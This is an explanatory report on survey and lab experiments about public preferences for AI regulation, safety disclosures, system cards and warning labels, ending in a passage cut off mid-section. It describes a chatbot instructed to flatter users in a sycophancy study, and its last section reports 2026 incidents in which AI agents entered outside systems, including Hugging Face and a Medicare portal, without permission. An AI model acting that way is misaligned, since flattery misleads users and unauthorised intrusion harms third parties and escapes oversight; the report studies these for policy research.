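In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Some proposals aimed to protect people from harm and others to promote innovation. When the two proposals in a pair differed on this, people chose the protective one about 61% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities, published the results in July 2026.

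The experiment measures how much safety matters to people when they also have other things to weigh. None of the proposals included disclosures, so it can't show whether people would rather see test results or accident records. Researchers could use the same method to compare disclosures.

### Nine pairs of proposals

The countries were Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each from online panels, using quotas for age, gender and education.

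The proposals varied in three features, which conjoint researchers call attributes. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each attribute had two options, called levels, so there were eight possible proposals.

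Three of the pairs concerned AI in the workplace, three policing and three warfare. Before each set, respondents read a short account of the possible benefits and risks, such as higher productivity and lost jobs. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred, with no "not sure" option, and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

The experiment described the two aims without quantifying them, so people who chose safety did not know how much innovation they were giving up or how many people the rules would protect. The wording may also have slightly favored safety, because the safety option mentions people and harms, while the innovation option doesn't mention anyone who would benefit. The researchers tried to offset this with the balanced introductions.

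### Random assignment and marginal means

The survey software set each proposal's features at random, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from a government or to apply internationally. If people chose safety proposals more often than would be expected by chance, the difference must be due to the proposals' aim.

Lundgren and Tallberg mainly report marginal means. The marginal mean for safety is the share of safety proposals that people chose, whatever their other features. An invented example with two attributes shows the calculation.

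| Proposal | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, developed by government | 100 | 60 |
| Safety, developed by firms | 100 | 54 |
| Innovation, developed by government | 100 | 46 |
| Innovation, developed by firms | 100 | 40 |

People chose 114 of the 200 safety proposals, so the marginal mean for safety is 57%, which is 14 points higher than the 43% for innovation. In the same table, the marginal mean is 53% for government and 47% for firms, a gap of 6 points. In this example, the aim mattered more than who developed the rules.

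Suppose that nobody had randomised the features, and that 90% of safety proposals came from governments while 90% of innovation proposals came from firms. If people chose each kind of proposal at the same rate as before, the gap between safety and innovation would grow to almost 19 points, because part of the preference for government rules would look like a preference for safety.

Marginal means understate how often people choose safety when they have the option. If both proposals in a pair aim at safety, one of them must win and the other must lose, whatever the respondent thinks of safety. Such ties pull the marginal means towards 50%. The share of people's choices that went to safety in pairs that differed is:

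1/2 + *g*/(2*d*)

Here *g* is the gap between the marginal means and *d* is the share of pairs that differed in aim. Because the software never showed two identical proposals, about 43% of pairs had the same aim, compared with the 50% expected if it had drawn every feature independently. A 12-point gap therefore means that respondents chose the safety proposal in about 61% of the pairs that differed in aim, compared with 62% under independent draws.

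### Safety against everything else

Across the seven countries, the gap between safety and innovation was 12 points. Respondents favoured government over firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each.

Americans in the conjoint experiment chose the government option in between 52% and 53% of the comparisons in which the two proposals differed on this point. That lead is surprisingly small compared with the result of the AI Policy Institute's survey six months later, in which 72% of the American voters who took a side preferred government-led to company-led safety standards.

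The surveys used different wordings and samples, but the format probably explains much of the difference in their results. The institute's respondents had only one thing to decide, so even a weak preference for government was enough to determine their answer. In the conjoint experiment, people could also see what the rules were for, and many seem to have cared more about that than about who would write them. The gap in support between an attribute's levels depends on how many people prefer each level and how much they care, whereas a single forced choice measures only how many prefer each option.

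The table gives the gaps by country, in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite level. The last column is the result of applying the formula above to the researchers' estimates.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Chose safety where proposals differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 | 69% |
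| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 | 68% |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 | 58% |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 | 53% |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 | 51% |

China and India are the main exceptions on safety. In both countries, the gap is slightly smaller than its margin of error (about 1.4 points in China and 3.2 in India), so it could be zero. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference about who develops the rules. Only Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

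Before the experiment, the survey asked whether AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and lowest in India, at 4.8. Chinese respondents seem to want regulation, especially by their own government, but they are about as happy for it to promote innovation as to protect people. A pollster who asked only the general question might have mistaken their support for regulation for support for safety rules.

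The preference for safety was similar across subjects, at 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. The preference for government disappeared when the subject was the workplace. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where restraint by one country is of limited use unless its rivals also hold back.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety, but left- and right-leaning respondents gave similar answers. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, officials who consult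 mainly well-placed professionals will underestimate how much the wider public wants safety.

### Mild support for every proposal

The ratings were much less informative than the choices. Every level averaged above the midpoint of 4, including innovation and control by technology firms. According to the researchers' regression, the most popular combination (safety, government, international) would average about 4.8, and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) about 4.5. Like Verasight's respondents, people approved of nearly everything when they didn't have to choose between options.

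This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in several major powers is misaligned with what citizens want, and they compare the least popular combination to the current American approach. Americans tended to prefer the alternatives, but the same regression suggests that the least popular combination would still win about 40% of its comparisons in the United States, so the public hardly rejects it outright.

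### Weights, attention and order

Several national figures depend on heavy weighting. Only 3% of British respondents, about 60 people, were in the lowest education group, and Dynata gave some people 16 times the average weight to make up for such shortages. When weights average 1, the design effect is roughly one plus their variance. That gives 4.6 for the United Kingdom and 6.7 for India, so the 2,060 Indian respondents were about as informative as 300 people chosen at random. Without weights, the preference for safety is statistically clear in both India and China, but the unweighted samples contain too few people with little education.

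Many respondents were not reading closely, and 39% failed a question that told them to ignore its apparent subject and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". The test was demanding because the instruction was buried in a long paragraph. Respondents who passed gave similar answers, with slightly larger gaps between options. Careless answers mostly push the marginal means towards 50%, so the true preference for safety may be a little stronger than the published estimate.

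Respondents also chose the first proposal in 56% of pairs. Being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. Random assignment stops this from distorting the results, because safety proposals appeared first as often as innovation proposals did.

Another order effect is harder to dismiss: compared with the first set of pairs, the preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third. The overall gap implies that it was only about half a point in the first set. Some people may have formed a view about government while answering, or become clearer about one they already had. The preference for safety did not show this pattern, which suggests that people already had it before the experiment.

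### Transparency and jobs in earlier experiments

Some earlier conjoint experiments on AI included transparency, meaning whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021), more than 1,000 Germans chose between personal AI assistants. They valued explainable assistants, but minor costs cancelled out that value. They hardly cared how much energy the assistants used.

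In a later survey about AI transparency and energy use, the same team asked Germans directly about government regulation of AI and found moderate to strong support (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023, *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*). The two studies asked different questions of different samples, so their results aren't directly comparable. But a person can consistently want the government to require greener AI and decline to pay for it alone, since one customer's choice has almost no effect on total energy use.

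Survey answers about safety disclosures therefore depend on whether respondents are asked as customers or as citizens. Someone who would ignore a system card and choose the cheaper chatbot as a customer might still, as a citizen, want every developer to publish one so that journalists and specialists can read it on their behalf.

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, studied how people weigh ethical concerns against economic ones. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India compared pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The table shows how much some features changed an algorithm's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, compared with an algorithm without the feature.

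| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that people like the respondent lose their jobs | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The Indian figure for job losses refers to a "somewhat high" risk. The samples averaged fewer than 190 people per country, so most of these estimates have margins of error of around 6 points, and small differences between countries mean little. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and those in India were mostly young, urban, educated men.

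Even so, the broad pattern resembles what Lundgren and Tallberg found six years later. Discrimination mattered a good deal in Germany and the United Kingdom, but the estimates for China and India were too small to distinguish from zero. Respondents in Germany, the United Kingdom and Chile also objected more to algorithms that are hard to understand than respondents in China and India did. Concern about jobs varied less between countries.

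Ehret's results show why a disclosure experiment should include benefits as well as safeguards. Respondents in all seven countries were less inclined to prohibit an algorithm that created jobs. A survey that offered only safeguards would have missed this and made people look more single-minded about ethics than they are.

### Two registered studies

*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes a planned British experiment that comes closer to testing preferences for disclosure, because one of its attributes is whether information about an AI system is public. Respondents imagine that they work for a local council and choose between two computer programs that help social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate.

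Without a program, social workers miss 10 children at risk out of every 100 referred to them, and needlessly investigate another 10. Each program reduces both errors by some number from 0 to 10. The programs also differ in whether information about them is public and easy to understand, public but hard to understand without an expert, or not public.

The design would let researchers express the value of public information as a number of children. If people were indifferent between publishing the information and catching two more children at risk per 100, publication would be worth two children per 100. The design also separates publishing information from making it easy to understand. Most system cards are public but hard to understand, so it would be awkward for developers if people placed little value on that combination.

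The study's registry entry, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Gibbons, 2025), gives August 2025 as the end date but lists no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

The other study, *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (2026), will test whether facing trade-offs changes what people care about. An and Zhu plan to have 2,000 people rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in AI systems that manage traffic. Most participants will then choose between systems that offer more of one and less of another, while a control group reads a neutral description. Everyone will then rate the three values again.

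If the ratings change, a conjoint experiment partly creates the priorities it measures. The results would still have some value, because real policy also involves trade-offs, and the opinions people hold after making some hard choices may be more useful. But they would describe only the minority of people who have thought about the problem. The registry gives an end date of December 31, 2026, and lists no results yet. Only 200 of the 2,000 participants will be in the control group, which makes the comparison less precise than an even split would.

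### An illustrative conjoint on disclosures

The design below is an illustration of how a conjoint experiment on frontier-model disclosures might work. Respondents would read that a company is about to release a new AI model, and that two plans for the release are under discussion. One choice might look like this:

| Feature | Plan A | Plan B | Level not shown in this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety-test results | Full results | One-page summary | Nothing |
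| Who ran the tests | The company | An independent evaluator | A government institute |
| Record of past accidents with the company's models | Not published | Serious accidents only | All known accidents |
| Notice of any new serious accident | Within 15 days | Within 24 hours | No deadline |
| Delay to the release | None | Three months | Six months |

The respondent would choose between two plans, rate both, and then see another pair with newly drawn features. Five attributes with three levels each give 243 possible plans. Each respondent would see only a few of these, but a random selection is enough to estimate marginal means.

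A person who prefers Plan A gives up an independent tester, an accident record and faster notice in return for full results and an immediate release. Any of these five differences might have decided that one choice. Marginal means calculated from thousands of choices would show how much each feature counts on average, and therefore whether people value publication or independent review more, which Verasight's poll could not show.

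The delay is there to act as a price. Suppose that having an independent evaluator instead of the company raises a plan's chance of being chosen by 9 points, and that each month of delay lowers it by 2. People would then accept about four and a half months of delay, on average, in return for independent testing. (This assumes that each extra month counts the same.)

Many people might like delay, as the Reuters/Ipsos poll suggests, which would make it a poor choice of drawback. If longer delays make a plan more popular, they can't be used to measure what people would give up for the plan's other features. The researchers would need a clearer drawback, such as a higher subscription fee, or months without a feature that helps doctors diagnose illness. A trial run with a few hundred people should reveal the problem before the main survey.

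The levels also need to be concrete. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suspects that an earlier conjoint on medical AI understated how much people care about accuracy because it described accuracy only in general terms. "Within 24 hours" is therefore a better level than "promptly", and respondents should see an example of a one-page summary before they value one.

How many people would it take? Bogiatzis-Gibbons calculated that 2,211 people making six choices each could detect a difference of 3 points, or 3.9 points after allowing for people who answer inconsistently. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 4,904 people. These figures agree with a standard formula for the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

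2.8 × √(0.5/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of times each level appears. With 2,211 people, 12 programs per person and six levels (the most for any attribute in the British study), *m* is 4,422 and the formula gives 3.0 points.

The disclosure experiment has only three levels per attribute, so each level would appear twice as often. Detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 1,100 people making six choices each, or about 1,850 with the same allowance for inconsistent answers, which is an ordinary size for a national survey.

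### Hypothetical choices

Choices in a conjoint experiment have no consequences, which may make people more generous towards worthy causes. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites research showing that people overstate what they would pay in hypothetical questions, perhaps especially for things that benefit everyone. The same bias is likely for safety disclosures, which also benefit everyone.

A study of immigration by Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons also cites, did find that attributes had similar effects in survey experiments and in real decisions. But people have usually heard a lot about immigration, and few have ever had to choose a disclosure policy. A hypothetical experiment is probably better at showing which disclosures people value most than how many months they would actually wait for them.

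Researchers could also check part of the result against behaviour by offering respondents a real test summary and a real accident record at the end of the survey and counting how many open each. This would measure curiosity rather than support for a policy, since people can want a document to exist without wanting to read it. Still, if respondents said they valued full test results highly but almost none opened even a summary, researchers would need to interpret the survey findings more modestly.

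### Averages that hide a majority

Marginal means combine how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with mild ones. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a warning from Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik that researchers mistake these averages for the majority's view.

Different mixes of preferences could in principle produce the 61% figure for safety. If 30% of people always chose safety and the other 70% chose innovation in 56% of comparisons, safety would win 61% overall, even though most people leaned towards innovation. The result would be the same if 61% of people always chose safety and everyone else never did.

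In a published reply, Bansak and colleagues argue that these averages are still meaningful because they measure how a feature changes the share of people who choose an option. That defence is fair if the question is how many votes a policy would gain, but it does not help an official who wants to know whether most people favour safety.

The conjoint results are unlikely to mask a majority that favors innovation over safety, at least in the United States, where 73% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll put safety ahead of staying in the lead. This evidence includes no equally direct check for Brazil or India, where the conjoint gaps were much smaller.

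A disclosure experiment could address this problem by estimating how preferences vary between people, as Bogiatzis-Gibbons plans to do. Perhaps a tenth of the public, including people who work in security or medicine, cares intensely about full test results, and the rest are content with a summary. An average would then make full results look moderately popular with everybody. The developer could satisfy both groups by publishing both.

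### Unrealistic packages

Random assignment can produce unrealistic combinations. For example, a plan in the disclosure experiment might have the company publish nothing about its tests but promise to report accidents within 24 hours. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai stress the need for realistic packages, which can mean showing plausible combinations more often than odd ones.

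The mix of proposals shown to respondents affects the averages most when the value of one feature depends on another. In the seven-country experiment, people's preference for safety was about the same whether governments or firms developed the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. In one of two statistical models, proposals that combined safety with government-developed rules did only about 2 points better than the separate effects would predict. A more realistic mix of proposals would therefore have changed the averages very little.

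Disclosures are more likely to interact. People may value full test results highly when the company tested its own model, because outsiders can then look for mistakes, but find a summary sufficient when an independent evaluator ran the tests. Or they might value full results only from an independent evaluator, because they see a company's own report as advertising, however long it is. A single average for "full results" would not show which of these is true.

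The solution is to report the value of publication separately for each kind of tester, but this requires a larger sample because each estimate would rest on fewer answers and comparing them would combine the errors of both. For attributes with two levels, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size.

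## Showing people the information: experiments on medical AI and news

Researchers who study medical AI and news have shown people actual disclosures, or realistic mock-ups, and recorded their reactions. In a conjoint experiment on frontier-model disclosures, people would instead choose between disclosures they had only read about. The medical AI and news experiments measure how reading a disclosure affects people's trust and decisions, which polls on frontier models rarely do. None of these experiments concerns the release of a frontier model. Most are about medical tools or news articles, and the ones that involve general-purpose chatbots concern advice on health or personal conflicts.

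### Eight facts about a heart monitor

Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested which facts about a medical AI product influence patients. The 340 participants were American volunteers from a health research registry. They read labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The instructions asked them to imagine that their doctor had recommended the product.

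In one of the study's two experiments, participants compared 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each fact raised the chance that patients picked a device.

| What the label said | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device (or no mention) | +19.3 | +13.3 |
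| High accuracy (or low accuracy) | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| A doctor checks the results (or no mention) | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| The AI improves on usual care (or no mention) | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients must opt in to data sharing (or must opt out) | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Medical experts endorse the device (or no mention) | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External validation (or internal validation) | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits (or reactive safety audits) | +0.1 | +0.7 |

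The margins of error are mostly between 2 and 3.5 points, so the exact order of the top four facts is uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

Every label mentioned audits, and the two versions differed only in whether the auditing was proactive or reactive, so the last row can't show whether patients care about safety information. They may care a great deal that someone audits the device, even if the kind of audit matters very little to them. Zhu suggests that phrases such as "device will be audited" reassured people who saw either version, especially as their doctor had supposedly recommended the product. Measuring how much safety information matters would require some labels that leave it out.

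In the other experiment, participants rated four labels one at a time. Mentioning regulatory approval roughly doubled the odds that they gave a label a higher rating for containing all the information they needed. It also raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the device by 73% and lowered the odds of a stronger wish for a second opinion by 37%. Patients who feel reassured therefore check less, which saves effort but is risky if the regulator did its job badly.

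Participants agreed that the label was easy to understand in 84% of ratings, but they also agreed that reading it was too mentally demanding in 27%. In at least 11% of ratings, the same person must have agreed with both statements about the same label, so some of the answers were probably careless. Zhu did not test participants on the labels' content.

Mentioning regulatory approval raised the chance of choosing to use a device by 20 points among patients who were comfortable reading health information, compared with 6 points among those who were less comfortable. About 78% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, so the averages in the table probably overstate how much mentioning approval would influence the general public.

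### Wanting information and liking the news

The figures in the table do not measure how much patients want to be given this information. Both labels in a pair gave the device's accuracy, so the 17-point effect on trust reflects a preference for an accurate device over an inaccurate one. Labels that mentioned approval or a doctor's oversight seem always to have said that the device had it. A patient who sees approval mentioned on only one of two labels may reasonably suspect that the other device is not approved.

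An experiment on system cards could easily run into the same problem. If people preferred a model whose card reported a low risk of helping with biological weapons over a model with no card, they might be choosing the lower risk rather than the disclosure. Researchers could separate these preferences by testing three versions, in which the developer publishes a reassuring result, an alarming result, or nothing. They could also ask people, before revealing the result, whether they want to see it.

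### The Danish survey of 2021

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports an early conjoint experiment on what people want from medical AI. In it, 1,027 Danish adults chose between AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose them or plan their treatment. Each person answered 12 questions, choosing each time from three systems and a "none of these" option. The survey company designed the sample to represent the adult population, and 61% of those it contacted completed the survey.

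Whether a physician kept final responsibility for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight of the attributes. Explainability, meaning whether the system's decisions were as easy to explain as a physician's, accounted for 27.3%. Whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination accounted for 14.8%, and performance for 6.6%.

Performance received a low weight mostly because of the study's design. In a conjoint, an attribute's weight depends on how far apart its levels are, and the worst system in this study performed as well as a physician. Respondents could ignore performance without risking a worse diagnosis than they would get today. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the result, but they left those systems out because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt them.

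When Zhu later varied accuracy from low to high, accuracy influenced patients about as much as a doctor's oversight did. Accuracy was also near the top of the Australian ranking of medical AI features. The Danish survey is therefore weak evidence that people would give up accuracy for an explanation. Its finding about physicians has more support, since a doctor's oversight was also among the strongest influences on Zhu's patients. Zhu's eight facts did not include explanations of individual decisions, so that study did not test the Danish result on explainability.

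The result on discrimination is the closest of the three to a safety disclosure. Respondents learned whether a system had been tested but not the results, and they still preferred the tested systems. Many presumably assumed that a tested system had passed. A frontier developer that announces a long list of tests without the results could benefit from the same assumption.

### Short and detailed notices in the news

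Readers may trust a newspaper less when they learn more about how it uses AI. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* by having people read short articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. They recruited 40 people around a university campus and analysed the answers of 34.

Everyone read four articles without any notice about AI. They then read eight more, in two sessions, with either a one-line notice or a detailed one at the top. The detailed notice, about 60 words long, listed what the AI tool had done, stated that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

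After each article, readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, and could spend a token to see its source. The researchers falsely told them that tokens were limited. After each session, readers rated the fictional news outlet and said whether they would subscribe to it.

| Outcome | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
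| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 30.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed notices lower trust and one-line notices do not, but their evidence is patchy. Detail made no difference to trust in political articles, and readers rated the outlet the same with detailed notices as with none. The decline appeared in the lifestyle articles and the subscriptions. Judging by the published percentages, only 18 people saw the detailed notices. When the AI tool had written most of the articles, 4 of those 18 would have subscribed, so a few different decisions would have changed the subscription result.

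The session without notices also always came first. By the later sessions, readers had practised with the tokens and may have tired of the articles, and either could have affected their answers. Comparing the one-line group with the detailed group avoids this problem because both saw their notices in the same sessions.

Even in that comparison, the notices differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed notice listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers of the detailed notice learned that the outlet used AI more extensively, and their lower trust may be a response to that rather than to the notice's length.

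At the end, the researchers showed all 34 readers both kinds of notice. Twenty-two preferred the detailed version, 11 preferred the one-line version, and one said it depended on how much AI the outlet had used. So most preferred the notice that seems to have made people less willing to subscribe. Eight of the 11 who preferred one line suggested adding a link or icon for anyone who wanted more information, which designers call detail on demand.

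Detail on demand would suit system cards, since a developer could put a one-page summary in front of the full document. But many people might never read past the summary, or even read that. Six readers predicted that people would skip the detailed notices, and some compared them to cookie banners. Another six said they had missed or ignored the notice in at least one session, even though the researchers had told participants to read each one before the article. The researchers left this second group out of the analysis, so the results describe only people who read the notices.

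### Lower trust and better judgement

A disclosure that lowers trust has not necessarily failed. Suppose a woman uses ten medical chatbots, five of them reliable. After reading about their risks, she gives up four unreliable ones and one reliable one. A survey would record a sharp fall in trust because she now uses half as many chatbots, but four of the five she still uses are reliable. If she had given up five at random, her trust would have fallen just as far, but on average only half of the remaining chatbots would be reliable.

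*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to achieve the better of these outcomes. The researchers recruited 500 US adults online to consider using chatbots such as ChatGPT for health information. A control group of 116 saw only the usual small-print warning that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards, each of which named and explained a risk and gave an example of a conversation in which the chatbot answered inappropriately.

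Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how chatbots produce their answers may have lowered trust a little further, but that difference could be due to chance.

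The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 among those who read the cards and 3.97 in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance. Many participants wrote that people should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

In the control group, the people who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, which suggests that trust fell at least partly among people who had trusted chatbots too much. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident about when to use it. Zhou and colleagues measured this knowledge with just two questions and made several such comparisons, so the result on trust in particular could be a fluke. They also did not check whether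 anyone made better decisions afterwards.

The effect of the cards also depended on what people wanted from the chatbot. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a disability or illness. People preferred the chatbot for company when lonely, whether or not they had read about its risks.

A disclosure can be worth having even when it makes people trust a product less. Half of the readers in the news experiment said they would think better of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI, because it was being open with them. Readers can respect an outlet's honesty and still not want to pay for its articles. Someone who decides against subscribing because of a notice has got some use out of it, although this would count against the notice in a survey of trust.

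### Reading, understanding and acting

Some participants also drew the wrong lesson from the examples on the risk cards. In one example, a chatbot's answer referred to the user's age, and a participant concluded that the chatbot was secretly collecting data. Another participant took an example about privacy to mean that the chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Others did not believe the examples. One said that the chatbot's answers were far worse than those of any chatbot they had used, and another attributed the difference to paying for a subscription.

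Misreadings like these are likely with system cards too. If a card reports that a model outscored experts on some biology questions, a reader could take this to mean that anyone with the model can make a virus. Another reader who has only used chatbots for everyday tasks such as finding recipes may find the whole subject far-fetched. Researchers could catch such mistakes by asking people to explain a result in their own words, which would test comprehension better than asking whether the text was clear.

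Even people who understand a warning may not be able to act on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users and agrees with them. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some people saw no warning. Others saw a banner throughout the conversation stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had also been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

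Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. These warnings did not clearly change how much people believed they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence that warnings change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence. That is a little too strong, because their results don't rule out that the stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be worth having. The warnings may have helped slightly, but they were clearly no substitute for a chatbot that flatters people less.

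The same limit applies to some of the information in a system card. A user who learns from a card that a model is prone to flattery may still feel vindicated after a conversation with it. The card would be more useful to a regulator or journalist who could press the developer to fix the model.

### Cards and seals of approval

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closer to showing the public a system card. The researchers gave people a short card and a report on an AI system's risks and benefits, and asked whether they would recommend or reject the system. Of the 235 responses, 105 came from members of the public and the rest from AI developers and compliance experts.

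Participants liked the card because it was concise and let them quickly grasp the main risks and benefits, though some thought it was too simple for complex decisions. Most readers in the news experiment preferred more detail, but the "detailed" notice was only about 60 words long, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. People may well want more than a sentence and less than a full report.

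A developer could go further and reduce the information to a seal or a single word. For *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) showed 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change how people judged specific scenarios. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification increased people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant.

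These results are a reason to be careful with a badge such as "independently tested" on a frontier model. It could reassure people who don't know what the tests covered or whether the model passed, much as mentioning approval made patients in Zhu's study less inclined to seek a second opinion. None of these experiments showed people a dangerous-capability result, so they leave open how the public would react to one.

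### People who never use the model

The patients in Zhu's study were deciding whether to wear a watch. A patient who dislikes what she reads on the label can decline, and the device's mistakes then cannot hurt her. She can also decline to use a new frontier model after reading that it is good at finding security flaws, but someone else could still use it to attack her hospital's computers.

Trust and willingness to use a product are therefore poor measures of whether a safety disclosure about a frontier model has worked. A person might stop using a chatbot after reading an alarming result about biological weapons, even though her own use was harmless and stopping protects nobody. Researchers would learn more by asking whether she thinks the company should release the model, what safeguards it should add first, and who should decide.

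People also need different facts for the two decisions. Knowing a medical AI's accuracy and its benefit over usual care helps a patient make a personal choice, while someone judging a model's release needs to know what other people could do with it, how well the safeguards would stop them, and what risk remains.

It is unclear whether people's priorities change when the decision affects them personally. In the Danish survey, people with chronic illnesses or recent hospital stays gave the attributes much the same weight as everyone else. In Zhu's experiment, however, mentioning regulatory approval raised the chance of choosing to use the device by 19 points among patients with a check-up in the past year, but by only 4 points among the others.

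Approval by the Food and Drug Administration and review by a doctor were two of the strongest influences on Zhu's patients, but neither has a close equivalent for frontier models in the United States. If a system card names an outside evaluator, readers might assume the evaluator approved the model, even if it only ran some tests and had no say over the release. An experiment could test this by showing some participants an extra sentence explaining what the evaluator did and did not decide.

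Public understanding may also matter less for a model release than for a medical choice, because specialists and journalists can read a system card on the public's behalf. A developer that knows it will have to publish a bad result may fix the problem first, which would protect people even if nobody read the card. These experiments could not detect that effect, because researchers rather than developers wrote the disclosures.

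## Notice of accidents: opinion during the AI agent incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without permission, and sometimes weeks or months passed before anyone else heard about it. Pollsters had good reason to ask how soon developers should report such accidents, and to whom, but the national polls that followed mostly covered AI's risks and the pace of its development. The best evidence of what notice the public wants comes from a Massachusetts poll that ended ten days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

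### When the developers knew

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By July 30 | July 30, when Anthropic disclosed it publicly |
| OpenAI's agents access a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June 18 | August | September 10, when OpenAI told the Australian government |
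| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion |

OpenAI covers the Hugging Face case in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

The Australian government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI was unaware of it for at least 44 of those days, then took between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting deadline normally runs from the day the developer learns of an accident, so it would not have shortened the time before OpenAI found out. Shortening that time requires better monitoring of what agents are doing.

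Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The Straits Times notes that neither company knew about the intrusion at first. A developer that reports everything it knows can therefore still disclose an incident later than the victim does.

### Which accidents count

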